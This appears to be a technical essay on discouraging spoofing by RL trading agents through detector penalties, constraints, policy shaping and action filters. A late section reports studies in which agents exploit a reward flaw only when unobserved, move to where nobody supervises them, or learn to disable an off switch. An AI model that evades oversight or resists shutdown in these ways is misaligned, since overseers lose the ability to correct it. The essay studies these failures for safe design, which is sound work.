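Byrd's penalty applies at the sale, but the misconduct starts earlier, when the trader places false bids. Q-learning can still discourage the bids because it includes later rewards in the value of an action. Suppose the trader can sell at once for 10, or pay 1 to place false bids and then sell for 25 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no penalty, placing the bids is worth −1 + 0.9 × 25 = 21.5. If the penalty reduces the reward for the later sale to 2.5, placing the bids is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.25. That is less than the 10 from selling at once, so the trader learns to avoid the bids even though the penalty never applies to them directly.

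This takes several attempts, because each update carries the penalty's effect back only one step. Suppose the designer introduces the penalty after the trader has learned to spoof, and α = 0.5. The first penalised sale lowers the Q-value of that sale from 25 to 13.75, but the Q-value of placing the bids stays at 21.5 until the trader places them again. Over the next three placements, it falls to 16.4, 11.4 and 7.6. A greedy trader would keep spoofing until the third of these updates, when the value drops below the 10 for trading honestly.

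The penalty has less effect on the purchase of the shares, which comes even earlier. The best Q-value after the purchase is now 10, from the honest sale, so the purchase is worth 8 again, as it was before the trader discovered the prohibited strategy. The penalty removes the extra value that misconduct had given to this legal action without making the action look bad. But if false alarms reduce the value of the honest sale to 8, the purchase is worth only 6.2.

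### A score for twenty actions and a state of a few facts

Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the probability of each possible reward depends only on the current state and action. Byrd's penalty breaks this assumption because Θ depends on the last twenty order actions, while the trader's state contains only a few yes-or-no facts about the present.

Two traders could each hold shares with no orders outstanding and sell honestly for 10. The one with a clean record gets the full 10. The other spoofed a few minutes ago and its window still scores 0.8, so it gets 2. The agent has a single Q-value for both situations, so it learns something like an average. Byrd's learning rate never falls below 0.1, so the latest reward always has a weight of at least a tenth and the average follows the agent's recent habits.

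This can trap an agent in misconduct. Suppose a trader's window is full of spoofing, so that the detector gives another prohibited sale a score of 0.9 and an honest sale a score of 0.8. The prohibited sale earns a reward of 2.5 and the honest sale earns 2, so spoofing has the higher immediate reward, although a trader that had always been honest would get 10. Only a run of honest trades would clear the spoofing from the window, and the agent cannot learn this from its state, because the state does not change as the window clears.

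The detector might also make the opposite error and give a low score to a first offence after a long honest period. In Byrd's eight-step example of spoofing, the trader cancels its false bids after the sale, when the agent has already collected its profit, so the cancellations count against the next sale instead. At Θ = 0.3, the reward for the prohibited sale would be 17.5.

Byrd's trader still ended up with low scores. It may have helped that Byrd treated each agent's first twenty actions as acceptable, so an honest sale could earn its full reward early on.

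One remedy is to put the record into the state. Each action has two possible types and two possible directions, so there are 4²⁰ possible windows, or about a trillion. That is far too many for a table, although a neural network could take the window as input. A simpler option would be to add one more yes-or-no fact to the state, such as whether Θ is currently above 0.5. The agent could then learn that a bad record lowers its reward, though two windows with the same score may still lead to different scores later.

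### Calculating the weight

Most designers choose λ by trial and error. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that a sum of task reward and normative reward is hard to tune, because the agent may favour one or settle on a compromise in which it neither behaves normatively nor can finish the task.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that a large enough weight always exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one policy satisfies the ethical objective completely. A high enough weight makes any unethical policy worse than the ethical one, and there are finitely many fixed policies, so the designer can use the highest weight that any of them requires.

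They also showed how to compute the smallest such weight, and tried it on a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the rubbish at someone else, which has an ethical reward of −10, move it aside, or put it in a bin, which has an ethical reward of +10. Throwing it is the fastest. The method compares the expected totals of the three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Penalty for throwing | Bonus for the bin | Best when the weight is |
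|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it at someone | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

An ordinary Q-learning agent trained with a weight just above 0.7 learned to use the bin.

The exact method is too slow for large environments. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later applied it to a multi-agent game, they had to shrink the game to two agents on a 3-by-4 grid. Mayoral-Macau is developing an approximate version that searches for the weight with deep reinforcement learning. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (2025) reports promising early results with five agents on the full-sized map.

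Two of the theorem's conditions cause problems for a trading agent. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, each with a fixed reward, which limits how much reward misconduct can earn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties altogether because, if rewards have no upper limit, some violation may always earn more than its penalty takes away. The profit from one trade is limited in practice, but the designer may not know the limit in advance.

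The theorem also assumes that the ethical reward is correct. If that reward is a detector's score, the most "ethical" policy is the one with the lowest total score. In the running example, that policy is to buy nothing, since even an honest sale scores 0.1. A weight large enough to satisfy the theorem would be above 89, and at those weights the trader buys nothing.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes every near-optimal policy admissible while keeping performance on the original task high. The designer specifies which actions are admissible in each state. Covering every near-optimal policy, not just the best one, is sensible because a learning agent rarely learns exactly the best one.

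If actions do not affect which state comes next, a simple formula gives the solution. Suppose the trader's final sale is a decision by itself and the honest option's reward must exceed the prohibited option's by 1. The smallest change, measured by the square root of the summed squares, lowers the prohibited reward from 25 to 17 and raises the honest one from 10 to 18, so it is half penalty and half bonus. But the bonus would also make buying shares look more valuable than it is, and might lead the trader to make purchases that lose money. When actions do affect later states, as they do in trading, Banihashem and colleagues proved that even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P = NP.

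### Setting a budget instead of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer choose how much misconduct to tolerate and leaves the weight to the algorithm. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

Here E means the average over many episodes, and b is the budget. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract λc from the reward, raising λ while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under.

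Suppose a prohibited sale has a cost of 1, an honest one has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.05 per episode. With λ = 10, the prohibited sale is worth 15 and the agent prefers it, so λ rises. With λ = 20, it is worth 5 and the agent switches to honest sales, so λ falls. The weight then oscillates around 15, and the agent's behaviour may oscillate with it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reports signs of this in simulated robots, where a standard algorithm of this type exceeded its limit on three of eight tasks even though it had access to the true costs.

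A single instance of spoofing can be an offence, so the natural budget is zero. No active trader could meet that budget with an imperfect detector. If honest sales score 0.1, λ would keep rising until the agent stopped trading. The designer therefore has to allow at least 0.1 per sale, and any higher budget would permit some real misconduct. At a budget of 0.14, the trader could spoof in 5% of its sales.

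The budget is also an average. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that average reward and average violations cannot distinguish an agent that meets a standard in every episode from one that meets it only on average. Ten violations on one day and none on the next nine average one a day, but a regulator might treat that very differently from one violation every day.

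### Learning the cost from people's judgements

All these methods need a cost for each step, but people often find it easier to judge a whole episode. Low and colleagues train a network using only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" labels for whole episodes or their opening parts. At each step, the network estimates the probability that the episode is still acceptable. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the previous one.

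If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.18, the third step receives most of the penalty, about 1.6 compared with about 0.05 for the second. The network also keeps a running summary of the episode, so it can score each step in context. Byrd's detector, by contrast, scores only whole windows.

The estimated probability can never rise again, because Low and colleagues assume that nobody can undo a violation. This assumption matters because a designer who penalized Byrd's trader for every rise in Θ and rewarded it equally for every fall would recreate the telescoping sum. Without discounting, the net penalty over a day would be the final score minus the first, which is at most 1 however often the trader spoofed.

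On the eight tasks in the main comparison, Low and colleagues' agents stayed within the cost limit on average, without knowing the costs or the limit. Training required between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled episodes per task. A simulator produced these labels from a known cost, so they were cleaner than human judgements would be. The method also did better than two alternatives in a small test with a human labeller and 100 labelled episodes per run. However, the labeller only had to say whether a simulated robot had fallen over, which is much easier to judge than a trader's intent.

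Developers of language models learn costs from comparisons instead. In Safe RLHF, by Josef Dai and colleagues (2024), people compare two answers, and the developer trains one model of helpfulness and another of harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this constrained approach to models that handle images as well as text. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), such methods need separate labels for the two objectives, whereas ordinary preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions. The method in that paper aims to learn safe behaviour from these mixed preferences. For the trader, separate labels are easy to get, because profit comes from the market and only misconduct needs human judgement.

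With a penalty, whether learned or hand-written, the agent also usually has to commit the misconduct before it can learn that it is penalised. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a live exchange each instance would be a real offence. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that the agent tries during training to satisfy the constraints, and its only source of information is yes-or-no human judgements. The method's guarantee requires many of these judgements, and in the leading term of its bound, halving the permitted error multiplies their number by 256.

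## Using the detector to rerank or block actions

A detector can also score the available actions before the agent chooses one, and a program can then make the suspicious ones less likely or block them without changing the reward. A penalty takes effect only after the agent has acted, but this method can stop misconduct the first time the agent would have tried it, as long as the detector recognises it in advance.

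### Treating advice as a label

Policy shaping began with human advice. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues considered a setting where a person watches an agent learn and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Most earlier methods turned these labels into rewards, so the designer had to guess how large the rewards should be. In a small version of the game Frogger, rewards above 1 could trap the agent in endless loops.

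Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as evidence about which action is best. Their method, Advise, needs one number, C, the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action a in state s. If exactly one action is best, the probability that it is a is proportional to

C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(the sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

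Dividing by a factor that all the actions share reduces this to [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(s, a). With C = 0.8, each "right" multiplies an action's weight by four and each "wrong" divides it by four, so a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out.

The agent also has a second set of probabilities from its own experience. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence. Suppose the trader's experience favours the prohibited strategy over the honest sale by 82% to 18%. One "wrong" label for the prohibited strategy lowers its probability to 53%, a second to 22% and a third to about 7%.

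The method tolerates inconsistent feedback because unreliable labels count for less and correct labels outnumber mistakes over time. With C = 0.55, a label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.22, so about 14 labels have the effect of two at C = 0.8. In tests with a simulated teacher who labeled about half of the agent's actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise learned faster than an agent without a teacher in both Frogger and Pac-Man. When only 55% of the labels were right, Advise learned about as fast as the agent without a teacher, whereas three methods that turned the labels into rewards all did worse than that agent in Pac-Man.

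The researchers gave Advise the true value of C in those tests. When the true value was 0.8 and they gave it 0.55 instead, most of the benefit disappeared. Overestimating C as 1.0 made learning faster in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), using 26 volunteers and an ordinary Q-learning agent with Boltzmann selection. The volunteers' labels helped more than those of a simulated teacher. On one Pac-Man board, the agent averaged 462 points with human labels, 444 with simulated ones and 426 with none. The simulated teacher marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, whereas people approved of several good strategies. A misconduct detector has the same advantage, because it flags only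 the prohibited strategy and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest.

However, a detector's mistakes do not average out. Advise assumes that each label errs independently, and Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that even a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. A trained classifier gives the same score whenever it receives the same input, so repeated scores add no information. Replacing the human teacher with a classifier therefore removes much of the method's protection against error.

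### Multiplying the Q-value

Byrd used the spoofing detector for action reranking as well as for penalties. Before each choice, the program tentatively adds each candidate action to the trader's 19 most recent order actions and has the detector score the resulting history. It then multiplies the candidate's Q-value by 1 − Θ and applies Boltzmann selection to the results:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) × [1 − Θ(a)]) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, j) × [1 − Θ(j)])

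Here Θ(a) is the score of the history with action a added. The multiplication affects only this choice, not the stored Q-values.

Suppose the honest sale has a Q-value of 1 and the prohibited strategy has a Q-value of 2.5. Without a detector, the trader chooses the prohibited strategy 82% of the time. If the detector gives the prohibited strategy a score of 0.9 and the honest sale a score of 0, the prohibited strategy's Q-value falls to 0.25 and its probability to 32%. Even a score of 1 would not ban the strategy, because it would only reduce the Q-value to 0, and the trader would still choose the strategy 27% of the time.

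The result depends heavily on the units of reward, even when the detector and the market stay the same. If the designer counts the same money in units a tenth the size, the Q-values are 10 and 25. The detector's score of 0.9 now reduces 25 to 2.5, and the probability of the prohibited strategy falls from almost 100% to about 0.06%.

Negative Q-values cause a worse problem. Suppose the honest option is worth −1 and the prohibited one −2.5, and the trader would choose the prohibited one 18% of the time without a detector. Multiplying −2.5 by 0.1 gives −0.25, which is higher than −1, so the probability of the prohibited option rises to 68%. This happens because the formula moves every flagged Q-value towards zero, which raises negative ones. A flagged action with a Q-value of zero is unaffected, so if all Q-values start at zero, the detector does not influence the agent's first choice.

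These effects follow from the formula, and Byrd does not report that the reversal occurred in the experiment. Q-values can be negative there because the trader pays for every request and can sell at a loss. Negative values are most likely to occur early in training, before the trader has made a profit.

The problem arises because ordinary Boltzmann selection depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, while the effect of multiplying a Q-value depends on how far it is from zero. A designer could prevent the reversal by shifting the Q-values before multiplying so that the lowest is zero. But a flagged action could then never fall below the worst available one. In the first example, the shifted Q-values would be 0 and 1.5, and the trader would still choose the prohibited strategy 54% of the time.

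Reward scale affected profits in Byrd's market even without a detector. With Boltzmann selection, the trader that could not cancel orders made money when its rewards were rescaled but lost an average of $58 a day with raw dollar rewards. Byrd suggests that large early rewards may have skewed its choices, and used rescaled rewards for the later agents. That scaling also determined how strongly the detector could influence the reranked agent, so reusing the formula with different units would likely change the amount of misconduct.

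### Subtracting, multiplying logits and mixing

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the sign problem by subtracting. If the moral classifier's score for an action exceeds the threshold, their program uses

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

with λ = 10, and otherwise it leaves the Q-value alone. Subtraction always makes a flagged action less attractive relative to an unflagged one. Under Boltzmann selection it divides the action's weight by the exponential of λ, which is about 22,000 for λ = 10. A single "wrong" label in Advise with C = 0.8 has the same effect as subtracting about 1.4.

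The table gives the probability, under several formulas, that the trader chooses the prohibited option when that option's score is 0.9 and the honest option's score is 0. The third row multiplies the agent's probabilities by 1 − Θ and rescales them, as Advise would if that factor replaced the human labels. The last row averages the agent's probabilities with those of a classifier that gives the honest option probability 1.

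| Method | Q-values 1 and 2.5 | Q-values 10 and 25 | Q-values −1 and −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 82% | over 99.99% | 18% |
| Multiply the Q-value by 1 − Θ (Byrd) | 32% | 0.06% | 68% |
| Multiply the probability by 1 − Θ | 31% | over 99.99% | 2% |
| Subtract 10 from the flagged Q-value | 0.02% | 99.3% | 0.001% |
| Average with the classifier's probabilities | 41% | 50% | 9% |

A λ of 10, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as effectively a ban, works as one only if the prohibited action's advantage is well below 10. If the prohibited action is worth 25 and the honest one 10, the trader still prefers the prohibited action after the subtraction, and λ would have to be almost 20 to bring its probability below 1%. Byrd's formula is the only one in the table that adjusts to large positive Q-values by itself. Its break-even score is 0.6 regardless of the units, as it was for the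 penalty.

A designer who subtracts a penalty can choose a very large λ, but a false alarm then bans a harmless action. If the detector wrongly flags an honest sale but not waiting, the trader will wait, no matter how profitable the sale would have been.

Al Nahian and colleagues applied policy shaping to an agent with a different design. One neural network, the actor, gives each action a raw score called a logit, and the usual exponential formula turns the logits into probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how good the choices are and guides the actor's training. In the version called GG-shaped, the program multiplies each logit by the same difference that GG-mix applies to the reward:

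logit′(a) = logit(a) × (L_norm − L_non)

This formula has the same sign problem as Byrd's, but worse, because the multiplier can also be negative. Suppose an actor gives a good action a logit of 1 and a bad action a logit of 2, and the multipliers are +1 and −1. The new logits are 1 and −2, and the probability of the bad action falls from 73% to 5%. Another actor might give logits of −2 and −1, which produce the same probabilities before reranking. Its new logits are −2 and 1, and the probability of the bad action rises to 95%. Whether the classifier helps or harms can therefore depend on a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the actor's behaviour without reranking.

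Mujtaba and colleagues leave the agent's training alone and intervene only when it plays. Their program turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities and turns the classifiers' scores for the available actions into a second set. It then mixes the two:

P(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

In this formula, α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. At α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and at α = 1 the classifier's scores alone determine its actions. The designer can change α, or the behaviour to discourage, without retraining the agent. Reversing the sign of a classifier's scores encourages the behaviour instead, and the researchers used this to undo the effects of earlier ethical training.

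Mixing is predictable because it averages two probabilities, so neither negative nor extreme Q-values can produce a reversal. However, it is a weak filter. If the agent would choose the prohibited strategy 82% of the time, the mixture chooses it at least (1 − α) × 82% of the time. To get below 1%, α must be almost 0.99, and then the agent's knowledge of the task has hardly any influence. Multiplying the probabilities rules out an action if either one is near zero, whereas mixing requires both to be low.

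Using several classifiers weakens each of them further, because the formula gives them equal weight. Suppose there are two actions and ten classifiers. One classifier detects killing in the first action with full confidence, and the other nine score both actions equally. The average still gives the first action a probability of 45%.

### What replaces a blocked action

A strict action filter removes flagged actions. Researchers also call it a shield, or an action mask if it limits the list of actions from which the agent chooses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, a shield can be based on a formal proof or on data. A shield that uses a learned misconduct detector is based on data, so its bans are only as reliable as the detector's scores.

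A filter that uses a learned detector needs a rule for what the agent does instead of a banned action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters that rest on proofs, which need such a rule too. Masking removes the banned actions and rescales the probabilities of the others. Other filters let the agent choose freely, then replace a banned choice with a random safe action or a fixed fallback. Projection replaces it with the closest safe action. This works for a steering angle, which the program can reduce slightly, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between selling shares and cancelling an order.

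*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the agent rank its actions so that the filter can run the first safe one. A Q-learning agent's Q-values already provide this ranking.

The choice matters for performance. Suppose a trader would use the prohibited strategy 70% of the time, sell honestly 20% of the time and wait 10% of the time. With the prohibited strategy blocked, it behaves as follows:

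| What the filter does | Honest sale | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the strategy and rescales | 67% | 33% |
| Substitutes a random safe action | 55% | 45% |
| Always substitutes waiting | 20% | 80% |
| Substitutes the next-ranked action, the honest sale | 90% | 10% |

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement worked better on average than masking or projection when they tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. It is unclear how far this applies to trading, where the safest-looking substitute may be to do nothing, which would earn no profit.

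### A learned Blocker for Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built an early filter of this kind from human decisions. They defined one event as catastrophic in each of three Atari games: the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

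For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The program recorded the situation, the proposed action and the decision. The researchers then trained a convolutional network, the Blocker, to predict those decisions from the game image and the action. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes. The Blocker then replaced the human for the next 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. A designer can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent can learn the task.

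The researchers originally wanted the Blocker to learn what a human would do in place of each blocked action, but they used simpler substitutes in the experiments. In Pong, the Blocker always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed only the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it picked an action the Blocker allowed. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt, so the method combined filtering with reward shaping.

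The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in the first two games but not in Road Runner, where the events were more varied. The successes depended on the agent misbehaving often at the start. In Pong, the researchers needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. These appeared once in every 166 observations, and a human took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so the work took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days.

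Blocking also changed which examples the researchers could collect. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after the human stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. It rarely went near the other two, and the researchers estimated that getting examples there would take about 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

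### Acting early enough

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing its last action. For example, the paddle can still turn back when it is just above the forbidden zone. Other failures become unavoidable long before they happen, so a filter that checks only the next action will intervene too late.

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by planning ahead. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Computing such limits requires a written safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. A program treats the situation as a game against the environment and allows only actions from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens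 next.

Nobody has a complete written rule for spoofing, so a trading filter has to rely on the detector's score for the proposed history. In Byrd's eight-step example of spoofing, the cancellations come after the sale. If the score stays low until the cancellations, the filter will allow the sale and then block the trader from canceling its bids. Other traders may then fill those bids, leaving the trader with shares it never wanted, but this would not undo the harm to whoever bought at the inflated price. The filter can prevent the misconduct only if the detector gives a high score to the sale or to one of the bids.

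### When the detector flags every action

The program of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees that at least one safe action always remains, provided that the model of the environment is right, but a learned detector can't guarantee this. In Byrd's design, the candidates share 19 of their 20 history entries, so if the recent record looks like spoofing, they may all get high scores.

The formulas respond to this differently. Suppose every candidate scores 0.9. Byrd's formula reduces Q-values of 1 and 2.5 to 0.1 and 0.25, so the trader chooses almost at random, taking the prohibited strategy 54% of the time. If the program subtracts the same λ from every Q-value, the differences stay the same and the agent behaves as if it had no detector. Hendrycks and colleagues' agent still committed some immoral acts even when a perfect source of labels replaced the classifier, which they attribute to the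 agent having no acceptable alternative.

If the detector blocks every action, a mask has no probabilities left to rescale, so the designer must provide a default. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a filter that hands control to a separate default policy when no action passes. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues never blocked the action that the Blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic. This always leaves the agent an action and still uses the detector's scores, but that action may also be a violation.

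*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks. The robot first tries to brake safely. If it can't, it reverses to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then searches a wider set of plans, and finally asks a human to take over. A trader has no fallback that is always safe. Waiting leaves its false bids in the market, cancelling them completes the prohibited pattern, and it cannot take back a sale. It could hand over to a human, but a firm would need to know how often this happens. The robotics paper recommends reporting the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping all the time is of little use.

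## What Q-learning learns under a penalty and under a filter

Q-learning builds Q-values from rewards, so a penalty changes them. A filter changes which actions the agent takes, but can leave the Q-values as they would be without a detector. The agent may therefore keep a high value for the misconduct, and for every legal step that leads to it, even if the filter always blocks the misconduct.

### A two-step example

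Suppose a trader holds shares and can either sell them honestly for 10 or place a deceptive order. The order earns nothing by itself. On the next step, the trader can either make a prohibited sale for 25 or wait, which earns nothing and ends the episode. The detector flags only the prohibited sale, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Without a detector, the order is worth 0 + 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so the trader prefers it to the honest sale. With Byrd's penalty and a score of Θ = 0.9, the prohibited sale is worth 2.5 and the order is worth only 2.25, so the trader sells honestly.

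Now suppose the designer leaves the reward alone and adds a strict filter after the trader has learned the original values. The trader places the order, the filter blocks the sale, and the trader waits. The next update changes only the Q-value of waiting, because that is the action the trader carried out, so the Q-value of the sale stays at 25. The update for the order uses the largest Q-value in the new state, whether or not the filter would allow that action, so the Q-value of the order stays at 22.5. In the next episode, the trader places the order again and the filter blocks the sale again.

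The filter has prevented every prohibited sale, but the trader now earns nothing when it could have earned 10. It also keeps placing deceptive orders, which may mislead other traders even if no sale follows.

Byrd's softer reranking formula would do worse here. At the second step it would reduce the sale's Q-value from 25 to 2.5, but the only alternative is worth 0, so Boltzmann selection would still choose the sale 92% of the time. To prevent this, the detector has to recognise the deceptive order itself. The honest sale would have the higher adjusted value only if the detector scored that order above 1 − 10 / 22.5, or about 0.56. Byrd's detector scores every proposed order, so it could intervene at that point.

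### When the executed action is not the chosen one

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. For a filter that removes banned actions and rescales the rest, the function is

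P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if a is permitted, and 0 if it is banned

where Z(s) is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. The function can also depend on the policy as a whole, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

Q-learning searches for values that satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward, and E averages over the possible next states s′. P_A does not appear in the equation because the reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, and the maximum covers all actions, including banned ones. The solution is therefore the same with any filter or none. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to this solution if it credits each reward to the executed action and meets two further conditions.

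One condition is that the learning rates shrink, but not too fast. A rate of 1/n on the nth trial of an action works. Byrd's minimum rate of 0.1 breaks this condition, so the trader's Q-values would keep fluctuating.

The other condition is that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. An action that the agent chooses but the filter blocks does not count. Epsilon-greedy selection normally guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action, but not when a filter can block the actions it chooses.

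### The price of continued exploration

The earlier paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied people interrupting a learning agent. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside. Its designers wanted it to learn the task as if nobody would interrupt it again.

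Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning does this, provided the interruptions leave enough room for exploration. Always interrupting the agent in some situation can prevent it from learning the best policy, so they capped the probability of an interruption and let the cap rise gradually to 1. One suitable cap for the nth visit to a state is 1 − 1/√n.

This is awkward for a misconduct filter because each exception lets through a violation. With that cap, a trader that always attempted the prohibited sale would succeed about 200 times in its first 10,000 visits and about 2,000 times in its first million, and the total would keep growing without limit even as the rate fell. On a live exchange, a firm would have to break the law repeatedly to meet the theorem's condition.

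Byrd's reranking formula meets this condition more easily than a strict filter because it never reduces an action's probability to zero. The detector depends on past actions, which makes a penalty unpredictable from the state. Under a filter, this dependence does not harm the learned values because, as Orseau and Armstrong point out, interruptions that depend on the past affect the policy and not the environment.

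### Why Sarsa responds differently

Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning. Its name lists the five things it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, instead of the one with the highest Q-value. In the two-step example, the trader places the order, the filter blocks the sale, and the next action is waiting. The target for the order is 0.9 × 0 = 0. After a few updates, the order is worth less than 10 and the trader sells honestly.

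Langlois and Everitt call this version empirical Sarsa. Their other version, virtual Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's policy before the filter changes anything, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same change to make Sarsa safely interruptible. The learned values therefore depend on whether the next action in the update has passed through the filter.

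Empirical Sarsa does better in the trading example, but its sensitivity to the filter can make it avoid supervision. Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which lowers its reward by 3.

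All 100 training runs of each method ended with the same policy:

| Learning method | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

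The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa went where nobody supervised it. The evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, behaved well while it was observed, then exploited the flaw once observation ended.

Q-learning scored worst, but Langlois and Everitt suggest that its behaviour may be preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A trading firm would get a similar warning if its logs contained thousands of blocked sales. In another test, Q-learning left an off switch alone, whereas empirical Sarsa learned to disable it.

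However, ignoring changes to one's actions is not always desirable. In another test, an agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made most of its later actions random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, while the empirical Sarsa agent avoided it.

### A strict filter from the first day

If a strict filter is active before training starts, the trader never makes the prohibited sale, and the theorem's exploration condition fails. The sale's Q-value stays at the value the designer gave it. If all Q-values start at 0, the order's Q-value is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the trader learns to sell honestly without finding out that deception is profitable.

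This depends on the starting values. Designers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration. At a starting value of 30, the blocked sale would stay at 30 and the order would be worth 27, so the trader would be stuck again, this time pursuing a reward that does not exist. In a neural network, the value of an untried action is a guess based on other actions, and the designer can't simply set it.

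Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, argue that a deep Q-learning agent cannot learn from its mistakes when a system simply rejects forbidden actions. They added a safety term to the training objective so that the network also learns from rejected actions. In their experiments, the agent ran into the constraints less often during training and approached a near-optimal policy faster.

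### Bringing the filter into the update

A more direct solution is to restrict the maximum in the Q-learning update to permitted actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over permitted a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

After the deceptive order, the only permitted action is waiting, so the order's value falls to 0 and the trader sells honestly. The prohibited sale after the deceptive order can keep its value of 25, since no update uses it.

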